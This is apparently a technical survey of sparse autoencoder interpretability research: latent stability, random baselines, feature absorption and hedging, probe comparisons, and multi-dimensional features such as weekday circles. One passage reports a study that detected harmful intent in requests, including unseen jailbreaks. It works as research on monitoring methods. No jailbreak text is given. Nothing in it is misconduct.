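Bricken and colleagues suggest that a network has a large set of very specific features, and that related features have similar directions. A small dictionary would then summarize these features, and the number of latents would only set the level of detail. Templeton and colleagues found evidence that a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency in the training text exceeded roughly one over the number of working latents. At that rate, a concept that appears once in a billion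 tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may still represent the rest as combinations of latents. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State could together represent New York City.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether an SAE could provide a complete list of basic units. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's performance when added, which shows that smaller SAEs fail to capture some information rather than just representing it in less detail. Others behaved like latents the smaller SAE already had and could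 only replace them.

Latents in larger dictionaries are not basic units either. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE often broke a latent down into several more general ones. A latent for "Einstein", for instance, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend either looking for basic units with other methods or choosing an SAE size that suits the task.

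The network may still represent Einstein as a single feature. Bricken and colleagues point out that related features often call for similar predictions, which favors giving them similar directions. "Einstein" and "scientist" would then share a component even if the network used them as two separate features.

The opposite can happen too, because the sparsity penalty can be lower when one latent represents a combination of features. In the invented layer, a French recipe with a value of 1 for both French and food has the activation (1.4, 0.2, 0). An SAE with a latent for each feature rebuilds this activation exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single latent for French recipes also rebuilds it exactly, with a value of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. With a top-k rule, the combined latent takes up one place instead of two. If French recipes are common enough and the SAE has latents to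 spare, training will favour the combined latent, although the layer stores two features at right angles. This may be why so many latents in the chess network detected combinations of pieces. The same pressure can make a narrow latent activate in place of a general one in some cases, which is known as absorption.

### The same activations from a different start

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn substantially different sets of latents. If latents were the network's own units, both SAEs should find the same ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent recurs across SAEs. They trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how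 many of the other 95 contained a latent whose direction matched, meaning a dot product of at least 0.7. This standard is generous because it accepts directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Just over half of the latents were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

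The unstable latents matter less to the network. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

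They also found that the SAEs agree more than matching single latents suggests. Unstable latents rarely reappear one by one, but as a group they occupy a similar part of the activation space each time. An SAE can describe the same subspace, such as a plane, using different sets of directions. The researchers demonstrated this with artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known directions. Eighty were unrestricted, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every start. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found a similar region for them. A feature that needs more than one dimension could cause the same ambiguity.

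This account is plausible for the unstable latents in GPT-2, but the evidence there is weaker. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues use, the unstable latents span about 60% as many dimensions as the layer has, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A randomly chosen subspace with 60% of a layer's dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of evenly spread directions, so we should expect substantial overlap between SAEs anyway. A region this large would also do little to help someone who wants to edit one feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

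The type of SAE makes a large difference to stability, as their comparison on the same layer shows.

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance accounted for | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

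The oldest type is the most stable and the worst at reconstruction. Its stability does not prove that its latents are correct, because every run could learn the same convenient combination, such as the French recipe.

### Random networks

An SAE can also find latents that seem interpretable in a network with randomized weights. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. It found many latents that each fired on a single token, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each latent from its examples, then used the description to judge whether the latent had fired on marked tokens in other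 texts. Latents from trained networks scored higher than latents from random ones in the smaller models, but the scores were similar in the larger models.

A random network can produce describable latents because its input is already structured. Any given word is absent from most texts, and a random network may pass this sparsity on. Heap and colleagues found signs of this in the tokens on which latents fired. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract features, while in random networks they still tended to fire on only one or a few. Structure passed on from the input would also explain why the SAE on a random chess network did so badly, since the position of a knight is not written in the input the way a word is.

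Two other tests separate trained networks from random ones better than the descriptions do. The first is whether latents are stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of the stable latents disappeared when they randomized GPT-2, even though descriptions of the remaining latents could still score well. The second is whether a latent affects sensible output, which a random network doesn't produce. The Arabic latent passes this second test.

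### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues put the randomness in the SAE instead of the network. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew, making each one from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE, all well regarded, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, where a direction counted as found if a latent had a dot product above 0.8 with it. The plain top-k SAE recovered 99.9%, which shows that the directions could be recovered from the activations.

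Good reconstruction is easy here because an SAE can choose a different 20 directions out of 3,200 for every input, whereas any fixed set of 20 would account for about 20% of the variance in 100 dimensions. With so many combinations available, even wrong directions can add up to something close to the right activation. In Shi and colleagues' terms, a rebuilt activation may be able to stand in for the original even though none of the directions has been identified.

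In a second version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others, as they seem to be in real networks. The four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues found that rare concepts in Claude had no latent of their own.

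Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder still, because real features are correlated. But their artificial layer is unusually crowded. By the estimate used for the toy model, 19 other active features in 100 dimensions produce typical cross-talk of about 0.44 when each has a strength of 1. In Gemma-2-2B, the language model they turned to next, 159 other features in 2,304 dimensions would produce about 0.26. Nobody knows how many features are active there, so we can't use the artificial test to estimate what share of a real network's features an SAE misses. The top-k design was the best at finding the true directions but the least stable on GPT-2, so neither test can replace the other.

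In the second half of their study, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with part of each SAE held at or near its random starting values. In one version, the decoder directions were fixed, so the SAE could learn only when to use them. In another, the encoder directions were fixed, so the SAE could learn only thresholds and decoder directions. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move as long as its dot product with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

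They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The first was the variance explained. The second was how well a language model could use written descriptions of the latents to predict which texts made each one fire. The third was how well the best single latent could classify texts by properties such as language or topic, and the fourth was the city test from *RAVEL*. The table gives the figures for one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

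| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance accounted for (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions (BatchTopK; chance is 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.88 | Not stated in the text | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Classification by one latent (BatchTopK; chance is 0.5) | 0.70 | Close to fully trained | 0.70 | 0.65 |
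| Editing facts about cities (BatchTopK) | 0.72 to 0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained SAEs, so researchers cannot use the usual scores to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. This is convincing for classification by a single latent. Each SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents, so a few will follow a broad topic by chance. A researcher who picks the best latent for each topic will get a good score even from random directions.

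Only the soft-frozen version comes close on the other measures, and it is much less random than its name suggests. A dot product of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, so it can consist of 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times a learned direction. Its encoder can also learn when each latent should fire. The versions with a fully frozen part do much worse at reconstruction and clearly worse at editing. It is safer to conclude only that an SAE can score well even when its directions are far from any true feature direction. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs in general.

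Their editing test uses labelled examples to select which of each SAE's tens of thousands of latents to transfer from one city to another. Part of each SAE's score may therefore come from this supervised selection and not from the dictionary.

### Editing with two latents

Trained dictionaries have a clearer advantage in a test that allows fewer changes. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model relies on three properties of such a sentence: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and the order in which the two first appear.

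Makelov and colleagues first used labels to build a dictionary of directions. The direction for "the answer is Mary", for example, is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. To change the answer from Mary to another name, they subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for the other name. An SAE's latents are not assigned to names in advance, so they looked for one latent to remove and one to add that would bring the activation closest to that of a sentence whose answer is the new name.

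They counted an edit as accurate if the model made the same prediction as when they inserted the real activation from that other sentence. They also measured how much of the original activation the edit removed. Without this second measure, an SAE could score well by having one latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in total. Swapping one such latent for another would always give the right answer, but it would replace all three properties at once instead of separating them.

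SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty did much worse than the labelled dictionary. Top-k and gated SAEs were competitive with it, particularly when the researchers chose latents by their effect on the activation instead of by their labels. Freezing the decoder directions at random values made the results significantly worse, so the dictionary had learned something useful about the task during training.

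This agrees with Korznikov and colleagues more than their headline suggests, because their fully frozen decoders also did worse at editing. Makelov and colleagues' control does not show how a soft-frozen dictionary would do when only two latents may change. Their best SAEs also had an advantage over the Golden Gate latent because they were trained only on activations from sentences of this one kind. SAEs trained on general text did worse, but researchers have to use general text when they do not yet know which features to look for.

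## Words that start with S: a feature detector that misses cases

The Arabic latent did not fire on the prefix "al-", but a different latent did. To find out how common such gaps are, researchers need a feature whose correct value they can check on every input. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) used the first letter of a word. Identifying that letter is trivial for people but not for a language model, which receives most common words as single tokens rather than as letters.

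The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, and ended with a new word for the model to complete. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word's position, using 80% of the words and keeping the rest for testing. They then searched each sparse autoencoder (SAE) in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Each letter usually had one obvious candidate, or at most a couple.

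The letter latents did not match the probes' F1 scores in any SAE. They tended to have high precision and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active latents per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

### The silence on "short"

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

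Latent 1085 also encodes the fact that "short" starts with S. The dot product between its direction and the probe's is only 0.12, about a fifth of the dot product for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. They measured how far the model's raw output score for the correct letter exceeded the average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this gap by more than 6, according to Shi and colleagues, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation.

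This is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general feature and the general latent stops firing there. It is worse than ordinary splitting. In another of the SAEs, "starts with L" is split between a latent for capital L and one for small l, and someone who finds both can use them together. The gaps in latent 6510 follow no such rule. This matters most to anyone who wants to use a latent to detect something like deceptive behaviour, because the latent could be right every time it fires and still miss cases.

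To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues collected words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's latents. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent had a much larger effect than any other in the ablation test and that latent's direction had a dot product above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. Average rates reached about 0.35, and they were higher with wider dictionaries and with fewer active latents per token. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on small Qwen and Llama models.

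These rates are rough. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, so about one random direction in nine would pass the 0.025 threshold by chance. That is well over a thousand latents in a dictionary of 16,000, so the count depends heavily on the ablation test. Chanin and colleagues don't estimate how often the whole procedure gives a false positive. The count also misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent still fires weakly. The method stops working from layer 18 onward, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

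### Why training favours the gap

The cause is the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" has the direction (0, 1), and that each feature has the value 1 when present. The second feature never occurs without the first, so "short" always produces (1, 1). Two SAEs, each with two latents and decoder directions of length 1, can represent these features differently. One SAE gives each feature its own latent. In the other, the second latent has the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71), which combines both features, and the first latent has the encoder direction (1, −1), so its activation is 0 on "short".

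| Word | Activation | Separate latents | Sum of values | Absorbing latents | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |
| "dog" | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Both SAEs rebuild every activation exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. If 20% of inputs are like "sun" and 5% are like "short", the average sum of values is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 with separate latents and 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 with absorption. The absorbing SAE therefore has the lower loss however small the penalty is. Its first latent detects S with perfect precision but 80% sensitivity.

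Absorption can also be partial. Let the first encoder direction be (1, −δ) and let the second decoder direction point along (δ, 1), with δ between 0 and 1. Reconstruction stays exact, and the sum of values on "short" is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so each step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove the same for decoder directions of unrestricted length, where the sum is 2 − δ. As Shi and colleagues point out, the proof compares only SAEs within this family, so it doesn't show that absorption is the best solution overall.

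Training produces absorption in practice, at least in a small case. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only with another, at the frequencies used above, the SAE absorbed the general feature and still recovered the two unrelated ones.

The general latent can weaken even if the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one. When the researchers let the specific feature occur alone in 5% of cases, the general latent had a value of 0.67 instead of 1 whenever both features were present. Varying the strength of the general feature had a larger effect. The general latent then fired at 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and not at all when the general feature fell to 0.75. A threshold high enough to exclude false alarms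 would miss many of these cases. Training rewards similar behavior in top-k SAEs, as with the combined latent for French recipes.

A good "starts with S" latent is possible. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a single ReLU latent can pick out a concept if and only if a flat boundary separates its instances from everything else. A linear probe needs the same kind of boundary, so where the probe succeeds, the encoder could have used that boundary too, but training produced a different one.

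### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A smaller dictionary should reduce absorption, which gets worse with width, but it can cause an opposite fault called hedging. Shi and colleagues describe how an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges features that tend to occur together. Hedging comes from the reconstruction loss, so removing the sparsity penalty wouldn't help.

The same two features show why. Suppose the SAE has only one latent, which reads and writes along the direction (cos θ, sin θ), with no added constants. At θ = 0 it represents "starts with S" and nothing else. With the frequencies above, the average reconstruction error is

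0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0 this is 0.050, but the minimum is about 0.038, at θ = 13°. The best single latent therefore mixes some of "short" into its direction. It still fires on every S word, but steering with it also pushes the activation towards "short". If the two features were only correlated, "short" could occur alone, and the latent would fire on that too. Absorption reduces a latent's sensitivity, while hedging reduces its selectivity and sometimes its precision.

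The number of active latents also matters. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found mixtures of correlated features when too few latents were active and a different kind of mixture when too many were. The study concluded that many commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. But a merged latent isn't always an error. In the network trained on Wikipedia passages, "December" and "Christmas" had partly aligned directions, so an SAE that merged them would have described the network correctly.

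Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, try to get the benefits of narrow and wide dictionaries at once. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the design. The latents have a fixed order, and the first m₁ of them must rebuild the activation on their own, as must the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The reconstruction loss adds up the errors of all these nested dictionaries:

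|h − ĥ₁|² + |h − ĥ₂|² + … + |h − ĥ_n|²

Suppose the inner dictionary in the example contains only the first latent. On "short", the separate design reconstructs (1, 0), with an error of 1, while the absorbing design reconstructs nothing, with an error of 2. Absorption adds 0.05 to the average error and reduces the penalty by only about 0.03λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above roughly 1.7. In an ordinary SAE, it lowers the total loss at any λ above zero.

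On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other SAEs, with competitive reconstruction. But their latents can still be redundant or combine several concepts, and different training runs don't reliably produce the same ones. Each inner dictionary is also a narrow SAE, so it should be prone to hedging. The design also imposes a hierarchy from general to specific, so finding that hierarchy in the latents doesn't show that the network has one.

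Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make the latents more consistent. After each training run, they ranked the latents in the innermost dictionary by their estimated effect on the model's predictions and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. They then froze that set's encoder directions and restarted training. After seven rounds, 197 latents in a dictionary of about 65,000 were in both of the last two selections. New SAEs built around these 197 scored better on several benchmarks. This shows that the latents stay useful when everything around them changes, but not that independent runs would find them, since each restart began with the selected directions already in place.

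### Against a probe with labels

A linear probe detects first letters better than a latent does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a much wider range of concepts. It took the concepts from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, with 500 for each of four layers (two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B). This should favour the SAEs, since every concept came with a latent that supposedly detects it. The methods trained on labels had 144 training texts per concept. The test texts included hard cases, which used a related word in a different sense.

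The scores are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text with the concept than to a randomly chosen text without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Needs labelled examples | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Language model asked whether the concept is present | No | 0.929 |
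| SAE latent that does best on the training texts | Yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without activations | Yes | 0.914 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | No | 0.695 |

The described latent trails the best method by 0.247, and using labels to choose a latent instead recovers 0.222 of that. Most of the gap therefore comes from the descriptions. The SAE usually contains a decent detector for the concept, but it isn't the latent whose description matches. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor result is partly due to the automatic descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

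Two things inflate the labelled scores. GPT-4o-mini generated the texts that contained the concept, while Gemma itself generated those that didn't, so a trained detector could score well partly by distinguishing the two models' text. This may help explain why word counts did so well. Korznikov and colleagues found that picking the best of thousands of latents also raises scores, even in a partly random dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that, with five latents per topic instead of one, their trained SAEs beat the partly random ones by 3.0% to 7.9% of the trained score.

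AxBench also tested steering. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the overall score combined the three ratings. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA (a form of finetuning that needs less compute) 0.615, the difference-between-averages method 0.239, and SAEs 0.165.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that the latents had the wrong labels. They relabelled them using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best latent-tag matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. A random sample of 100 latents with their original descriptions scored as poorly as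 before.

This is good evidence that better labels help. But popular forum tags are easier concepts than those in AxBench, and prompting also scored higher on them. Easier concepts can't explain all of the improvement, because the relabelled latents nearly caught up with prompting on how well the text included the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen claim in the paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they took most of their baselines from AxBench and didn't rerun them on the new tags.

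The reply also provides little evidence about detection. When Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to tags, they scored the latents as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, which penalizes false alarms heavily and misses only lightly. A latent that misses many cases because of absorption could pass this test and still steer well, because steering requires only a suitable direction.

### Detection in difficult conditions

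Training without labels might still help in another way. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less able to fit accidental patterns, and so do better when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another.

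Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

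They then made the tasks harder, with as few as two training examples or with one class making up only 5% of the data. The SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting, although the procedure chose them for as many as 40 tasks. The researchers also compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong, and when the test texts differed from the training texts. The SAE probe did worse on average. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post.

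This failure differs from the one in AxBench because the latents for these probes were selected using labels, not descriptions. The latents contained usable information, but restricting a probe to them gave no advantage over using the original activations. The descriptions did help explain some errors. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for scientific materials, and keeping only the most relevant of its eight latents raised its AUROC on altered texts by 0.024.

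Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a more serious problem in 2025, when they tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They had 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from different sources. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals, and the test jailbreaks did not appear in training. Other requests contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as a word count.

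| Detector | Training data | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Single SAE latent | Poor fit | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good fit | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Linear probes do not always transfer this well to new data. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation could use every latent at once, but it was still significantly worse on the new data. The SAE had therefore lost some of the information the probe needed, and choosing or describing latents better could not recover it.

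Smith and colleagues gave SAE research lower priority after this and similar results elsewhere, but they did find the latents useful for checking data. Using them, they found that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They removed these differences before comparing the methods. This probably helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on the brackets.

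Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the comparison was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give a sparse probe that generalizes much better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim specific to SAEs. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind work, replied that he would have accepted a slightly lower score, but that such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection is strong against the results with one or twenty latents, because those probes did worse only under a limit on the number of latents. Smith and colleagues also allow that the network may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept. The objection is weaker against the test on the reconstruction, which had no such limit.

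## Days of the week: a feature with more than one dimension

A single latent also can't fully represent some features. Each latent has one decoder direction, so it can only add more or less of one thing, but some features have values that don't run from less to more. The days of the week, for example, repeat, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the seven days in order around a circle. A circle takes up two dimensions, which raises the question of whether it is one feature or two ordinary ones. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

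- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of two separate groups of cases, and b is always 0 in one of them. Dog breeds would be an example if each breed had its own direction, because a dog normally has only one.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. The coordinates of a point on a unit circle are not independent, because x² + y² = 1 however we rotate the axes. Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measure how close a feature comes to each condition. To test for a mixture, they find the narrow band around a line that contains the most points. Even seven perfectly spaced days score at least two sevenths on this measure, because a line can pass through any two of them. The days are therefore irreducible only to a degree, and the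 researchers accept that the degree is partly subjective.

The researchers found the circle of weekdays with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They expected an SAE to represent an irreducible feature with many latents that point in similar directions, so they grouped latents by direction and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30 for irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Few other groups were as easy to interpret, and the researchers don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

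### Two days from Monday

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", combining seven starting days with seven durations. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 also has a circle of days but got only 8 right, about as many as it would by guessing.

On a circle, adding days is a rotation. If Monday is day 0, day n sits at (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)). Moving forward two days is two sevenths of a turn, or about 103 degrees, which takes the point (x, y) to

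(−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y)

The table compares this with numbering the days along a single direction and adding 2.

| Starting day | Position on the circle | After the rotation | On a line, plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (−0.22, 0.97), Wednesday | 0 + 2 = 2, Wednesday |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.22, −0.97), Saturday | 3 + 2 = 5, Saturday |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (1, 0), Monday | 5 + 2 = 7, no such day |
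| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.62, 0.78), Tuesday | 6 + 2 = 8, no such day |

No other arrangement of the days along one direction would work either. A linear step on a single number can only multiply it and add a constant, and here it would have to turn each day's value into the value of the day two days later. Multiplying by a positive number keeps the seven values in order, so the step could only map them onto one another by leaving each one unchanged. Multiplying by a negative number reverses their order, so applying the step twice would return every day to its own value. But moving forward two days brings Monday back only after seven repetitions. A single direction can still record which day it is, but adding days would then take a nonlinear step, such as one that subtracts 7 when needed.

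The researchers then edited the model's representation of the starting day. They trained a probe to map the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle, replaced that point with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the predicted day depended mainly on the point's angle.

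These results are good evidence that the circle can carry the starting day, but they don't show that the model does the sum by rotation. Because the edit averaged away everything else, they also leave open whether the model normally uses other copies of the day as well.

The SAE's plane also worked better than the probe's when reused at a different layer. The researchers fitted both planes at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where editing in the SAE's plane brought the average score gap between the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe's (lower is better). When they reused the planes at layer 6, the gap was −2.32 with the SAE's plane and 0.03 with the probe's. They found the SAE's plane by grouping latents without labels, and needed labels only to locate the days within it.

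### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is longer and more twisted than a circle. When a text has lines of limited width, the model has to predict a line break wherever the next word won't fit. Its input doesn't include the length of any word, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains.

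Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten latents tracked the character count, each active over its own range of counts. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. Usually two were active at a time, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. The researchers then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a winding curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

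A linear probe can predict the count well even if the model stores it along a winding curve, because such a curve can still progress steadily along some direction. The probe's R² of 0.985 therefore does not establish that the model stores the count along one direction, though many researchers would take it as a sign of that. In Shi and colleagues' terms, the count is accessible to a linear probe, but the probe has not identified how the model represents it.

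The extra dimensions help the model compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which is a dot product between transformed activations. Suppose, for simplicity, that both curves are circles, with count i at angle is and width k at angle ks. A head that first rotates the count by ε steps computes

score = cos((i + ε − k)s)

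The score is largest when k − i = ε, that is, when ε characters remain on the line. The same rotation works for every width. If each quantity were a single number, the score would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both and doesn't indicate that the line is nearly full.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that perform this rotation on the real curves. One head gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish the distances. Two dimensions would be enough for the rotation. The additional dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which keeps neighbouring counts further apart. If 150 counts were spaced evenly around a plain circle, neighbouring counts would be only 2.4 degrees apart.

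Removing the six-dimensional subspace hurt predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other predictions, so the edit was fairly selective. Setting the count to a different value changed whether the model broke the line. Because some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" in records of code changes, the researchers also predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the count. It did, while most of 180 other two-character insertions had only moderate effects. This comes close to supporting the strongest claim in Shi and colleagues' list, which is that an account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to.

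*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, reports that model size alone does not determine how well a model handles line breaks.

### One curve, many latents

The ten counting latents cover one curve, though they look like ten related features. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (May 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In compact capture, a few latents act as coordinates for the whole curve. In shattering, each latent covers its own small stretch. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents cover overlapping stretches.

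The full paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports mostly dilution in Llama 3.1 8B, across five types of SAE. On the curve for temperature, for instance, a latent labelled as cold weather fires at one end and another labelled as extreme heat fires at the other. On the curve for years, some latents track the decade, while others fire on years with the same final digit. Each label may be right for its own latent, but no single label shows that the model has a temperature scale or a timeline.

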